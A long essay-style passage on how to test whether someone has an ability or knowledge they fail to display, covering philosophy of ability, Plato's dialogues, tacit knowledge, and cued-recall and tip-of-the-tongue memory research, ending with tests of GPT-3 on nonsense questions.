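Kenny's position would be stronger with an independent account of what it takes to have an ability. The traditional account, which goes back to David Hume, is the *conditional analysis*, on which a person has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. This sounds close to a truism, and it suggests that we can easily test people by having them try.

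For the injured man, the analysis gives different answers depending on what counts as trying. If trying to speak English means making an effort to say something, he can try but fails, so he lacks the ability. But trying to say a particular English sentence seems to require having it in mind, and he cannot think in English. The nearest situation in which he tries to say it may then be one in which the injury has worn off and he succeeds, in which case the analysis implies that he has the ability. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) mention a similar problem in *Agentive Modals* with Len, who is in a coma. Len could try to walk only if he were awake, and then he would succeed, so the analysis implies that he can take a walk, when in fact he can't.

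Keith Lehrer, who took part in the debate about Jean, gave the best-known counterexample of this kind in 1968. Someone offers a bowl of red sweets to a man who has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. He would succeed in taking one if he chose to, but he cannot choose to, so it seems wrong to say that he can take one.

The analysis also fails in the other direction. A good golfer tries an easy shot and misses. She was able to make it, but it is false that she would have made it if she had tried, because she did try. Her miss is what this report calls a slip, and the conditional analysis does not allow for slips. One reply is that the analysis concerns only specific abilities, and that the golfer lacked the specific ability on that occasion. Romy Jaster's more recent theory requires only that people succeed in a sufficiently high proportion of the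 relevant situations in which they intend to, which amounts to a low slip rate. Whether someone has an ability then depends on which situations are relevant. The injured man's success rate is zero in situations where he has the injury and close to 100% in those where he does not.

Mandelkern and colleagues propose a different repair, on which someone can do a thing if some action is "practically available" to them and they would do the thing if they tried that action. If a gust of wind blew the golfer's ball off course, she could still have made the shot, because aiming further to the right was available and would have worked. For the man with the phobia, taking a sweet may not be an available action.

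What is available to a person depends partly on what they know. Suppose Lizzie faces a hundred buttons, one of which wins a prize, and she has one try. She can press the winning button, but it is not clear that she can win the prize, because she does not know which button to press. Similarly, every candidate in a multiple-choice exam can tick the correct box, but that does not mean every candidate can answer the question.

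Kittle (2023) replies in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* that the phobia is still a problem for the analysis. If the man has never noticed his phobia, he can deliberate and reasonably decide in favour of taking a sweet. This seems to make the action available to him, yet he cannot try to take one. Kittle also argues that the analysis is circular. Trying to do something is usually understood as already acting, so asking whether someone can try repeats the question of what they can do.

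Mandelkern and colleagues do not claim to define ability in more basic terms, and they say that availability varies with context, so the circularity may trouble them less than Kittle thinks. But it limits what the analysis can tell us about the injured man, because the question is whether he can try. For most tests, the conditional is still a useful guide, provided the tester has separate reason to think the person can make a proper attempt.

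Mandelkern and colleagues explain general abilities by what would happen in enough normal situations, and Kittle objects to this too. Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music. Each has an ability to memorise cards, but it is hard to say what conditions are normal for it. Kittle answers that the speaker's intentions determine which conditions matter. A tester who reports that Marty "cannot memorise a pack of cards" after testing him at a heavy metal concert has left out the most important detail, which is the music that was playing.

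### Masks

One can also treat the man's injury as a *mask*, which hides a disposition without removing it. Rose and Schaffer treated Kate's panic this way. A *fink* instead removes the disposition just when it would show itself, as when a glass would turn to steel the moment before a hammer hit it. The man's injury is a mask because Chomsky specifies that his language structures are undamaged.

Michael Fara and other "new dispositionalists" say that to have an ability is to have a disposition to do the thing when one tries. Since masks leave dispositions in place, the injured man can keep his ability even though every attempt fails. Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that the theory inherits some of the problems of the conditional analysis. Randolph Clarke objects that a person is, in an ordinary sense, unable to act if something would stop them and they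 have no say in the matter. He grants that the person may keep "the unimpaired competence". His position is close to Chomsky's complaint, but the disagreement is now mostly about which of two real things should be called "ability".

Saying that a disposition is "masked" explains a failure only if there is separate evidence that the disposition exists. Without that requirement, one could say that everyone who has never studied English has a masked ability to speak it.

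### Kept or relearned?

Suppose doctors think there is a 60% chance that a real patient's language structures survived an injury like this one. If he would be silent at first either way, his silence leaves the estimate at 60%. In the formula for a failed test, his slip rate is 1 and his guess rate is 0. But if 80% of patients with intact structures speak within a year, and no other patients do, a silent year lowers the estimate to 23%.

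If he speaks again, he may have relearned English. Chomsky excluded this by stipulation, but a patient in an English-speaking hospital hears English all day. A sudden return would be hard to explain as relearning. A gradual return would also suggest that something had survived if it took much less time than learning English the first time. Testing him on words that nobody had used around him since the injury would also help. If only the words he had heard or practised came back, relearning would be the better explanation.

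His old mistakes would be especially useful evidence. Chomsky mentions that many English speakers think "livid" means "flushed", while the dictionary says "pale". If the patient used to make this mistake, and makes it again after a year among people who don't make it, he probably did not get the word from them. One such word could be a coincidence, but a dozen, along with his old accent, would be hard to explain unless he had kept his own English.

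When a treatment restores his speech, doctors also need to know whether the treatment supplied the language. Chomsky accepts that there could in principle be a pill that gave people knowledge of Spanish. Such a pill would work on someone who had never learned Spanish, whereas the L-Dopa in his example restores English only to people who already knew it. The natural control is to give the same treatment to someone who never knew the language. If that person starts speaking it too, the patient's recovery is no evidence that he had kept any of the language.

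Real injuries can combine loss with blocked access. Languagehat's *If This Is Tuesday I Must Be Speaking Arabic* repeats the neurolinguist Michel Paradis's account of an Austrian who had been fluent in German and Italian. After a head injury, he could speak to his wife only in what remained of his Italian, and to his doctors only in what remained of his German. He had apparently lost some of each language. But from their own conversations with him, his wife could have concluded that he had no German left, and his doctors that he had no Italian.

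## People who know something but cannot put it into words

Chomsky's patient could not use his English at all while he was ill. More commonly, people act or judge well and fail only when someone asks them to explain what they know. Plato's dialogues contain many such failures, because Socrates, their main character, keeps asking people to define things they talk about every day.

In Plato's *Laches* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1924), two fathers ask the Athenian generals Laches and Nicias whether their sons should learn to fight in armour. Socrates says that nobody can advise them on making the boys virtuous without knowing what virtue is, and he narrows the question to courage. He also says that people who know what a thing is can say what it is, and Laches agrees.

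In Plato's *Laches*, Laches expects to find it easy to say what courage is. A courageous man, he says, stays at his post and faces the enemy. Socrates points out that Scythian horsemen fight while fleeing, and that the Spartans at Plataea ran from the Persians before turning to beat them. Laches then suggests that courage is endurance of the soul, and agrees that it must be wise endurance, since courage is noble and foolish endurance is harmful. But he also thinks that a soldier who holds out because he knows help is coming is less brave than the man holding out against him, and that an unskilled diver who goes down a well is braver than an expert. Foolish endurance now seems to be courage, which contradicts what he agreed earlier. Laches is annoyed because he feels that he knows what courage is but cannot put it into words.

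There is some evidence that Laches is right about himself. Socrates refutes both definitions by using Laches' own judgements about particular cases, and someone with no idea what courage is could not have made those judgements. But Laches also holds that courage is always noble, that foolish endurance is never noble, and that the diver's foolish endurance is courage. These cannot all be true, so his trouble is not only a lack of words.

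### Geach's objection and two defences of Socrates

In 1966 the philosopher Peter Geach accused Socrates of a fallacy. Wolfsdorf (2004), in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, quotes his main complaint: "We know heaps of things without being able to define the terms". According to Geach, Socrates holds that people cannot know they are applying a term correctly unless they can give a general criterion for it, and that examples cannot help them find the criterion. No inquiry could then begin, because nobody could trust an example before having the definition.

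A common reply is that Socrates requires a definition only for disputed cases, but Wolfsdorf thinks this is too lenient. In the *Hippias Major*, Socrates seems to require one for every case. He imagines a critic asking how he will know whether someone has spoken beautifully, or done anything else beautifully, when he does not know what the beautiful is.

William Prior (1998), in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, accepts that Plato made this demand but denies that it is a fallacy. Plato's word *episteme*, usually translated as "knowledge", implies being able to explain what one knows. People may lack *episteme* of the many things Geach has in mind and still be right about them. The demand also does not make examples useless, because an inquirer needs only reasonable confidence that some of them are genuine. An early naturalist could start with a list of fish that included herring, carp and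 whales, notice that most of them had gills, and strike out the whales.

This seems a good answer to the charge that inquiry could never begin. Wolfsdorf objects that the naturalist succeeds only because most of the animals on the list really are fish, whereas Socrates has no equally secure starting point. Wolfsdorf counts 25 proposed definitions in six early dialogues, and finds that Socrates lists examples and asks what they have in common only once, in the *Laches*. Socrates usually tests a definition against general assumptions that he does not defend, such as that courage is noble.

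Futter (2017), in *Socrates' Search for Laches' Knowledge of Courage*, offers a different defence, arguing that Socrates never infers that Laches is ignorant. Socrates assumes that Laches knows what courage is, treats his mistakes as failures of speech, and tries to reconstruct the knowledge in words. His questions would then be an attempt to draw out what Laches knows. This reading fits what Laches says about himself, but if every mistake is a failure of speech, nothing Laches says could count against his knowing. Futter reads the exchange with Nicias differently, holding that Socrates reduces Nicias to self-contradiction. Laches contradicts himself too, so it is not obvious why only he should get the benefit of the doubt.

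### The slave and the double square

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates claims that questions can draw out knowledge a person never acquired in this life. He holds that the soul learned everything before birth and that what we call learning is recollection. To demonstrate this, he questions one of Meno's slaves, who has never studied geometry.

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet and an area of four square feet, and asks a slave how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The slave says four feet, then three. Socrates leads him to see that these give areas of sixteen and nine, not eight. The correct length is √8, or about 2.83 feet, which cannot be written exactly as a fraction. This may be why, in Lamb's translation, Socrates tells him that he can just show the line if he would rather not work out a number. The offer removes the auxiliary demand of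 giving the length as a number, but the slave still cannot answer and admits that he does not know. Socrates counts this as progress, because the slave will now want to look for the answer.

Socrates then puts four of the original squares together into a large one and draws a diagonal across each. The four diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts an original square in half, so the tilted square contains four halves. The original square contains two halves, so the tilted one has twice its area, and its side is the diagonal of the original.

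| What Socrates does | How the slave responds | Who supplies the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the side of the double square | Says four feet, then three | The slave, wrongly |
| Asks how the squares on those sides compare with the right area | Finds that one is four times the original and the other is nine square feet | Mostly the slave, by counting and multiplying |
| Asks him to point to the right line | Says that he does not know | Nobody |
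| Draws the diagonals and asks whether they cut the squares in half | Says yes | Socrates |
| Asks how many halves each square contains | Says four and two, and that four is twice two | The slave, by counting |

Socrates himself introduces the diagonal, which is the answer to the original question. In Benjamin Jowett's translation, the slave makes eleven replies after that. In five he only agrees with Socrates, in one he says that he does not understand, and in five he gives a number or points to a line. His agreement is weak evidence, because earlier in the lesson he also agreed that the square with four-foot sides had an area of eight square feet, although that mistake was his own, not Socrates's suggestion.

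The slave in Plato's Meno does more than say yes to Socrates. He objects when he is lost and counts the halves himself, so he understands more than someone who has only heard that the answer is the diagonal. He could evidently count, multiply and follow a short proof before Socrates arrived. The lesson brought out those abilities and supplied the construction. Socrates argues that the slave must have had the knowledge before birth because nobody had ever taught him geometry, but Socrates had just taught him some. A fairer test would have left the slave alone with the four squares to see whether he drew the diagonals. Socrates could also have suggested a wrong line in the same tone of voice to see whether the slave agreed to that too.

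Even after the slave succeeds, Plato does not quite credit him with knowledge. Socrates says that true opinions have been stirred up in him "as in a dream", and that he would come to know if people often asked him the same questions in different forms, though a few lines later Socrates inconsistently speaks of the knowledge the slave "now has". Plato later compares a man who knows the road to Larisa with one who has never travelled it but has the right opinion about it. Both guide travellers equally well. But the slave's opinions are not yet stable. Plato says that true opinions, like the statues of Daedalus, run away unless someone ties them down by working out why they are true.

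One could therefore ask the slave again a week later, with a different square and no diagonals drawn. He could work out the answer again if he remembered why it was right, but if he remembered only that it was "the slanted line", a confident stranger might talk him out of it.

### Birds in an aviary

Plato's *Theaetetus* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1921) contains an early model of knowing something without having it ready to use. Socrates wants to explain how someone can think that seven and five make eleven. That person knows both eleven and twelve, so they seem to mistake one thing they know for another, which baffles Socrates.

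His solution starts from a man who has bought a cloak but is not wearing it, so he possesses the cloak but in another sense does not have it. In the same way, someone who keeps birds in an aviary possesses all of them but may have none in his hand. The birds are pieces of knowledge. Learning something is catching a bird and shutting it in the aviary, and using that knowledge requires catching it again. A person who answers "eleven" when looking for twelve has caught the wrong bird. In these terms Kate, the unconfident examinee, spent a minute unable to catch a bird she owned and then caught it without recognising it.

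Plato immediately finds a difficulty. If the man is holding his knowledge of eleven, he should recognize it as eleven, and it would be absurd for knowledge to make him wrong. Theaetetus, the young mathematician talking with Socrates, suggests that there may be birds of ignorance in the aviary too. But a man who catches one takes it for knowledge, so he has confused knowledge with ignorance, and the original puzzle returns. To tell the birds apart, he would need further knowledge about them, perhaps in a second aviary, and then a third. Socrates imagines a critic ridiculing these extra aviaries (text from Perseus, a digital library).

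The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* traces the aviary's problem to the fact that its birds do not have different aspects. People can think of the same number as "the sum of 5 and 7" or as "the integer 12", and may not notice that these are the same. This seems right, and it also fits Laches, who recognises courage in a retreating horseman but not in a general formula. The aviary is a reasonable model of drawing a blank but a poor model of giving a wrong answer, because it does not explain how people check what they have retrieved.

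### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *that* something is true, such as that Elizabeth died in 1603, from knowing *how* to do something, such as swim or tell jokes. He thought that a great deal of knowledge is of the second kind. He was arguing against the view that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then applying it. People can consult rules well or badly, since they can pick one that does not suit the situation. If consulting a rule well required consulting another rule first, nobody could ever start. In an earlier lecture, Ryle imagined a poor chess player who memorises everything a good player can tell him and still plays badly.

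*Tacit knowledge* is the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for knowledge that people cannot fully state. His best-known example, in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is riding a bicycle. Riders keep their balance by steering in the direction they are falling, and at a given angle of lean, the radius of their curve must be proportional to the square of their speed. At a lean of five degrees, the radius is about 10 metres at 3 metres per second and about 42 metres at 6 metres per second. Hardly any cyclist could state this rule, and memorising it would not keep a beginner upright.

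Riders' explanations can even be false. Wilbur Wright, who built bicycles before aeroplanes, asked dozens of riders how they turned left. Nearly all said that they turned the handlebar to the left. In fact, they had been turning left successfully for years by first turning it slightly to the right, which tipped the bicycle over to the left. Some agreed to this when Wright questioned them further but, as with Meno's slave, it is hard to tell whether they already knew it or learned it from the questions.

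Polanyi's other example, in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), is easier to test. People can recognise a face among thousands without being able to say how. Police artists got more information from witnesses by giving them pictures of many different noses, mouths and other features to choose from. The pictures might bias a witness, but someone who had never seen the suspect could assemble a good likeness from them only by luck, so a witness who does so must have remembered more of the face than they could describe.

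In their 2001 paper *Knowing How*, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that Ryle was wrong to separate knowing how from knowing facts. If Hannah knows where to find a newspaper, she knows of a particular place that she can find one there. Similarly, they say, if she knows how to ride a bicycle, she knows of a particular way of riding that it is a way for her to ride. She does not need to think of this fact first, just as people use their knowledge that turning a handle opens a door without reciting it. Nor does she need to describe the way she rides. She can get on the bicycle and say "this is how", much as the slave answered one of Socrates' last questions by pointing to the diagonal.

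But a beginner who watches Hannah can also point and say, truly, "that is a way for me to ride", and then fall off. Stanley and Williamson reply that Hannah thinks of the same way of riding under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly as something for her to do. Critics suspect that this reintroduces Ryle's knowing how under another name. The suspicion is hard to dismiss, because Hannah still seems to differ from the beginner in being able to ride. However, neither Ryle's theory nor Stanley and Williamson's gives a tester any reason to treat Hannah's inability to describe what she does as evidence that she doesn't know how to ride.

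### When a failed explanation counts against knowledge

How much a failed explanation matters depends on what the person claims to know. Suppose that 95% of people who can ride a bicycle cannot explain how they balance, and that 99% of people who cannot ride cannot explain it either. If there was a 50% chance that someone could ride, a failed explanation lowers it only to 49%. Now suppose that a student claims to be able to prove Pythagoras's theorem. If students who can prove it fail to write out a proof 10% of the time, and those who cannot prove it never succeed, a failure lowers a 50% chance that the student can prove it to 9%. Proving a theorem means giving the reasons it is true, so failing to give them is direct evidence that the student cannot prove it.

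The same person can claim an ability or claim knowledge. John Stuart Mill tells how Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century English judge, advised a colonial governor who had to preside in court without legal training. Mansfield told him to give his decisions boldly, because they would probably be right, but never to give his reasons, because they would almost certainly be wrong. If the governor claims only to decide fairly, his bad reasons matter little, and his record of decisions is much better evidence. If he claims to know that the law requires a particular decision, and why, bad reasons count heavily against that claim.

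Laches' failure is therefore weak evidence about whether he is brave or can recognise bravery in others. But the fathers had asked for advice on their sons' education, and a good adviser should be able to give some reason why fighting in armour would make a boy braver. His failure is some evidence that he is not a good adviser, though it is not decisive, since people teach cycling without knowing Polanyi's rule. Nicias does better at first, defining courage as knowledge of what to dread and what to dare. Socrates remarks that Nicias got his wisdom from his friend Damon. If Nicias was only repeating a formula, he may have understood courage no better than Laches did.

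## Words remembered only when a cue is given

Plato never explains how anyone could check that a bird the owner fails to catch is still in the aviary. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) found a way to check whether words that people fail to recall are still in memory, by testing 929 high-school students in the Toronto area on word lists.

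Each student heard one list, once, from a tape recorder. The name of each category, such as "weapons", came before its words, such as "bomb" and "cannon", and the students knew they had to remember only the words. The nine lists covered every combination of three lengths (12, 24 or 48 words) and three category sizes (1, 2 or 4 words). The students then wrote down all the words they could remember. Half of each class had booklets with blank numbered lines, and the other half had booklets that also listed the category names. Nobody had told them the booklets would differ, so both halves should have had the same amount in memory when the test began.

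Students given the category names recalled more words on all nine lists, although the difference on the list of 12 words in three categories could have been due to chance. The gap grew with the length of the list and shrank as the categories got larger. It was widest for 48 words in 48 categories, where students recalled about 35 words with the names and about 16 without them. For 24 words in six categories, they recalled an average of 15.1 words with the names and 13.4 without them.

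Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that many of the missing words were *available* but not *accessible*. Information is available if it is stored in memory, and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the present conditions. A *cue* is a hint given during the test, such as a category name, and can make available information accessible.

Failing to recall a word that is still in memory is a slip, so the experiment gives a rough estimate of how many failures were slips. On the list with 48 categories, students without cues missed about 32 words, and they would apparently have recalled 20 of them, or about 60%, if given the category names. On the list of 24 words in six categories, they missed about 11 and would have recalled fewer than 2 of them, or 16%, with the names. These are minimum figures, because better cues might have helped students recall more.

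The difference between the lists makes sense because the names reminded students of whole categories they would otherwise have missed, and a student with only six categories to remember seldom needs such reminders. The names did not help students recall more words within a category. On lists with more than one word per category, students recalled an average of 2.32 words from each category they remembered at all, with or without the names.

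Afterwards, everyone took a second test with the category names. Students who had already been given the names scored almost the same as before, averaging 21.20 words compared with 21.17, so a second attempt alone did not help. Those seeing the names for the first time improved on every list except the one with 12 words in three categories, but they did not catch up with the other half. Perhaps their first attempt had made some of the remaining words harder to retrieve, or some words had faded from memory in the meantime. Tulving and Pearlstone did not analyse these scores further because they could not assume that the two halves still had the same words available.

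### Guessing with the help of a cue

A student who sees "four-footed animals" can write "cow" without remembering it from the list. The category names might have raised scores partly by making correct guesses more likely, as the naughty teddy bear may have done. Students given the names did write more wrong words from the right categories on nearly every list.

Tulving and Pearlstone estimated the effect of guessing from published norms, which record the words that people produce when they hear a category name. The average list word had a probability of only 0.065 in these norms, which is in effect the rate at which people who never heard the list would guess it. A student who guessed blindly at all 48 single-word categories would get about three words right, but students given the category names recalled nearly 20 more words from that list than students without them. Guessing explains little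 even on the list of 24 words in six categories. Students given the names wrote 3.1 more words than the others. If these were all guesses, about 0.16 would be right by luck, but the students got 1.7 more right.

Another control is to give some people a misleading cue. Freedman and Landauer (1966), in *Retrieval of long-term memory*, asked common-knowledge questions and found that the correct first letter of an answer helped people more than a wrong letter or no letter. The wrong letter controls for the effect of seeing a letter and trying again. But a correct letter also narrows the options for someone who never knew the answer. The ideal comparison would be with people who had never come across the answers, but such people are hard to find when the questions test common knowledge.

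A student could also guess by thinking of cow, horse, dog and rat, and writing down whichever sounded familiar. This would require some memory of the list, but less than Tulving and Pearlstone claimed, which was that students had stored enough to reproduce the words. Their calculation does not exclude such guessing, and the best evidence on it comes from Tulving's later experiments.

### Words on the tip of the tongue

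People sometimes feel that they know a word but can't recall it. According to Alan Brown's *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* (1991), this happens about once a week, and about half the time people find the word while the feeling lasts. Roger Brown and McNeill, in *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon* (1966), produced the experience in the laboratory by reading definitions of 49 rare words, such as "sampan" and "nepotism", to 56 students. Students who felt sure they knew the word and were about to remember it guessed its first letter and number of syllables, and wrote down any similar words that came to mind, before the experimenter read out the word.

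The definition of "sextant", for example, put nine students in this state. They thought of some words that were similar in meaning, such as "compass", and others that were similar in sound, such as "secant" and "sextet".

The students had 360 tip-of-the-tongue states in all. In 233 of them, the student either recalled the word or recognised it when the experimenter read it out. Brown and McNeill report that students guessed the first letter correctly in 57% of these 233 cases, but their own breakdown adds up to 117, or 50%. Both figures are far above 8%, the share of words similar in meaning that happened to begin with the right letter.

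In 95 cases the students found the word themselves, which is the clearest evidence that it was available. In the other 138, they only agreed that the experimenter's word was the one they had been looking for. They still got 42% of the first letters right, so they had something stored, but it may not have been the whole word. Brown and McNeill considered that a person might store only a fragment of "sextant", such as two syllables, an initial S and a final T. That would be enough to recognise the word but not to produce it. Someone with only this fragment should also accept an invented word like "sekrant", but Brown and McNeill did not test this. They preferred the idea that the middle letters are stored faintly, because people sometimes recalled the word without help. This is a good argument for the words people recalled, but a weaker one for the words they only recognised.

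They also did not ask for first letters from students who were not in the tip-of-the-tongue state (Cleary and Schwartz, 2025, *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*). Koriat and Lieblich added this comparison in 1974 and found that people had more partial information in the state than outside it. But in 2023, Huebert and colleagues looked only at the guesses people made and found that they were no more accurate in the state than outside it. People in the state guessed more often. A correct first letter is therefore some evidence that a person has stored part of the word, but a strong feeling of being close to the word does not make the letter more likely to be correct.

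In *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (1965), the psychologist J. T. Hart studied a broader experience, the *feeling of knowing*, in which people believe they would recognise an answer they cannot recall. He asked 22 people, and then another 16, general-knowledge questions such as which planet is the largest. They predicted whether they would recognise each answer they had missed, then took a multiple-choice test. Hart concluded that the feeling was a "relatively accurate indicator" of what they had stored in memory.

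People seem to be only modestly accurate at predicting which missed answers they will recognise. In *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) had 32 students rank the questions they had missed by how likely they thought they were to recognise the answers. The students then chose the right answer from four options 49% of the time, which means they recognised about 32% of the answers if they guessed blindly at the rest. The correlation between ranking and recognition was 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. When a student got one of two questions right and the other wrong, the one ranked higher was the correct one about 65% of the time, leaving ties aside, compared with 50% by chance.

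Hart thought that people have an internal monitor that detects whether an answer is in memory without retrieving it. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, argued instead that people infer whether they know the answer from whatever comes to mind while they search, such as fragments of the word, related facts and wrong answers. The feeling of knowing is usually right because more of this material tends to come to mind when people have learned the answer. But wrong material can produce the feeling too. Koriat (1995) found that it was stronger for questions that readily prompt answers, regardless of whether people went on to recognise the correct one.

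Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) also found that a question's difficulty for people in general predicted a student's later performance better than the student's own feeling of knowing the answer. This is a problem for the idea of an internal monitor, because if students could inspect their memories directly, we would expect their predictions to be better than those based on averages. A student who says "I know this, it just won't come" is therefore giving the teacher some evidence of knowledge, but weaker evidence than it feels to the student.

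### Cues that were there when the person learned

Tulving and Pearlstone's category names may have worked so well partly because the students had heard them together with the words. Thomson and Tulving (1970), in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, tested whether a cue helps because of its usual connection with a word or because the person stored the two together. Students studied lists of 24 words. For the word BLACK, for example, the strong cue was "white", which often makes people think of "black", and the weak cue was "train", which rarely does. In the first experiment, 15 students were tested under each combination of study and test conditions, and the table shows the average number of words they recalled.

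| How students studied the words | No cue at the test | Weak cues at the test | Strong cues at the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 14.1 | 11.1 | 19.0 |
| With weak cues | 10.7 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| With strong cues | 12.2 | 9.2 | 20.2 |

Weak cues helped only the students who had studied with them, and the others did worse with weak cues than with no cue. According to the *encoding specificity* hypothesis, a cue helps only if the person stored the word in relation to it during learning, so strong cues should have been useless to students who had studied with weak ones. If the usual connection between the words was enough, strong cues should have helped these students as much as they helped students who had studied the words alone. The actual result, 13.9, was between these two predictions.

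Thomson and Tulving suspected that some students had ignored the weak cues while studying, so in their second experiment they first gave students two lists with weak cues at both study and test. The students recalled an average of 18.3 words. They studied a later list with weak cues again, but some unexpectedly got strong cues at the test. Those students recalled about 5.5 words, while a group given no cues recalled 7.1. A teacher who offered these students strong cues such as "white" would conclude that they had forgotten three-quarters of the list, when weak cues such as "train" would probably have brought back most of it.

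In a third experiment, Thomson and Tulving told students which cues were new, to rule out confusion. Students again recalled far fewer words with new strong cues (33%) than with the original weak ones (73%). When weak cues replaced strong ones, recall fell to 3%. Thomson and Tulving could not explain this, since useless cues should have left students no worse off than no cues.

The hypothesis can also become circular. Strong cues helped students who had studied the words alone, and a defender can say that they must have thought of "white" when they saw BLACK. But if we decide whether a cue was part of the learning by whether it works, no result could count against the hypothesis. Thomson and Tulving partly avoid this by choosing the study cues themselves and predicting which test cues will fail. The hypothesis is more convincing in these cases than as a law about all cues.

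Recognising a word is normally easier than recalling it, but people sometimes fail to recognise a word that they can recall when given its original cue. Recognition is therefore not always the most sensitive test of memory. Tulving (1968), in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, had 16 students learn 48 pairs, such as TOOTH-ACHE and AIR-PORT, until they could supply the second word of every pair twice in a row. The students then had unlimited time to tick the words they had just learned on an alphabetical sheet of 96. They missed an average of 4.6 of the 48, or about 10%.

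Guessing probably doesn't explain their perfect recall, because half of the students had learned different pairs with the same first words, such as TOOTH-PICK and AIR-CRAFT. They may have been too cautious on the recognition test, since on average they ticked fewer than one word they had not learned, and bolder students would probably have missed fewer of the learned words. But they had just recalled all the words they missed when they were shown the first word of each pair. Tulving's explanation is that, for some students, TOOTH was a better cue for remembering ACHE than ACHE on its own. He expected them to do at least as well on the recognition test as on recall if it had shown them TOOTH as well.

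People given a cue might think of several candidates and pick the familiar one. If all cued recall worked like that, nobody could recall a word that they would fail to recognise. Koriat (2000), in *Control Processes in Remembering*, describes a later experiment by Tulving and Thomson in which people studied "cold" together with "ground". Some of them produced "cold" in response to "hot", but did not recognise it as a word from the list. Thinking of candidates may therefore be part of how some cues work, but recognising the right one can itself depend on a suitable cue.

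So no single test format is always the most sensitive. The best one depends on how the person learned the material, which the tester may not know. Koriat mentions divers who learned words on land or underwater and recalled them better in the place where they had learned them. The same change in surroundings generally doesn't affect recognition. Kate's teacher might find out more about whether she has 1603 stored by repeating the sentence her friend heard her recite than by showing her four dates. Someone who fails one kind of test should get to try another, which need not be one that most people find easier.

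### Relearning, and whether a memory can be gone

A person who can neither recall nor recognise something may still relearn it faster than they would learn something new. Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own relearning in the 1880s, using lists of nonsense syllables. Nelson and colleagues cite earlier findings that relearning is a more sensitive test of memory than recognition. In their second experiment, people's feeling of knowing an answer they had failed to recall predicted how well they relearned it.

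Relearning is unusual among these tests because it gives people the answer. Nelson and colleagues compare this to adding a 2-gram weight to a 3-gram weight, because the new study adds to whatever was already in memory. One correct answer after relearning therefore doesn't show that the person had kept any memory of it, so the experimenter has to compare old material with new material that is equally hard to learn. If people remember 60% of the old words after one more look, and only 40% of comparable new ones, they must have kept some memory of the old words. They may have kept parts of many words or all of a few, and the averages don't identify which words they kept.

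Success on any of these tests can show that something is stored, if the controls are good. Failure is harder to interpret because there is always another cue to try. Tulving and Pearlstone warned that nobody can infer what is available from what is accessible, and thought that stronger cues might have brought back even more words. They did not claim that all the missing words were still stored, and their results are compatible with some having decayed or been erased by later words.

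Even waiting can help people remember. Koriat describes a 1967 experiment in which Tulving tested people's recall of the same list three times in a row, and they recalled only about half of the words every time. In another study, people spent an hour a day trying to name their high-school classmates. After ten hours they were still coming up with new names, which would have been counted as forgotten if the study had stopped after the first hour.

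A person's history can sometimes show that a word is not stored, because nobody has stored a word they have never met. If the person did once learn the word, experiments can only make it improbable that the memory survives, and relearning is probably the best place to start. Suppose people look once at 100 words they learned in the past and 100 comparable new words, and then remember 40 of each. If the words are treated as independent trials, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points. Up to 23% of the old words could then still be in memory, assuming that a stored word always comes back after one look. The same 40% scores with 1,000 words of each kind would lower that limit to about 7%. Both limits would be higher if stored words came back less reliably.

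Someone could still claim that every old word remains in memory, but as with masked competence in children, the claim is testable only when it is more specific. The person making it would have to name a cue that should bring back a particular word, and say how often that cue would produce the same word from people who never learned the list.

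## GPT-3 and the nonsense questions

A *language model* is a program that takes some text and estimates how likely each possible *token*, a word or part of a word, is to come next. To get an answer, a user types in a text called the *prompt*, and the program picks a next token, adds it to the text and repeats. Picking tokens according to the estimates is called *sampling*, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much chance it involves. At temperature 0 the program always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. At higher temperatures, it picks less likely tokens more often.

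In July 2020 the software engineer Kevin Lacker tested GPT-3, a new language model from OpenAI (Lacker 2020, *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*). He began every session with OpenAI's standard prompt, which consisted of five general-knowledge questions with correct answers. GPT-3 did well on ordinary questions, such as how many eyes a giraffe has and who was president in 1801. Lacker then asked questions that nobody would normally ask. GPT-3 answered that his foot has two eyes, that the sun has one, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When he asked whether it understood these questions, it answered that it did.

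Lacker wrote that GPT-3 didn't quite know how to say that a question was nonsense. He also warned that the standard prompt contained no nonsense questions and that a different prompt might change the results, so his test did not show that GPT-3 was unable to recognise nonsense.

Nick Cammarata of OpenAI soon found a prompt that got GPT-3 to reject nonsense questions. He pointed out that GPT-3 continues a text in whatever way seems likely, and every question in Lacker's prompt had a factual answer. Cammarata added an introduction describing a conversation with a "brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, followed by two examples of nonsense questions with that reply.

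*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a larger test, run at temperature 0. The prompt began with 13 sample questions, five of them nonsense. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 new nonsense questions, including "How much does red weigh?" and a version of Lacker's question about the eyes of a foot. It still answered sensible questions of the same form, correctly giving a chicken two eyes and a cow two kidneys.

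Two of the five nonsense samples were almost word for word Lacker's own questions about sporgling a morgle and jumping from Hawaii. GPT-3 could then have rejected those two questions by copying the sample reply, so they were no longer useful as tests. The 15 new questions do not have this problem.

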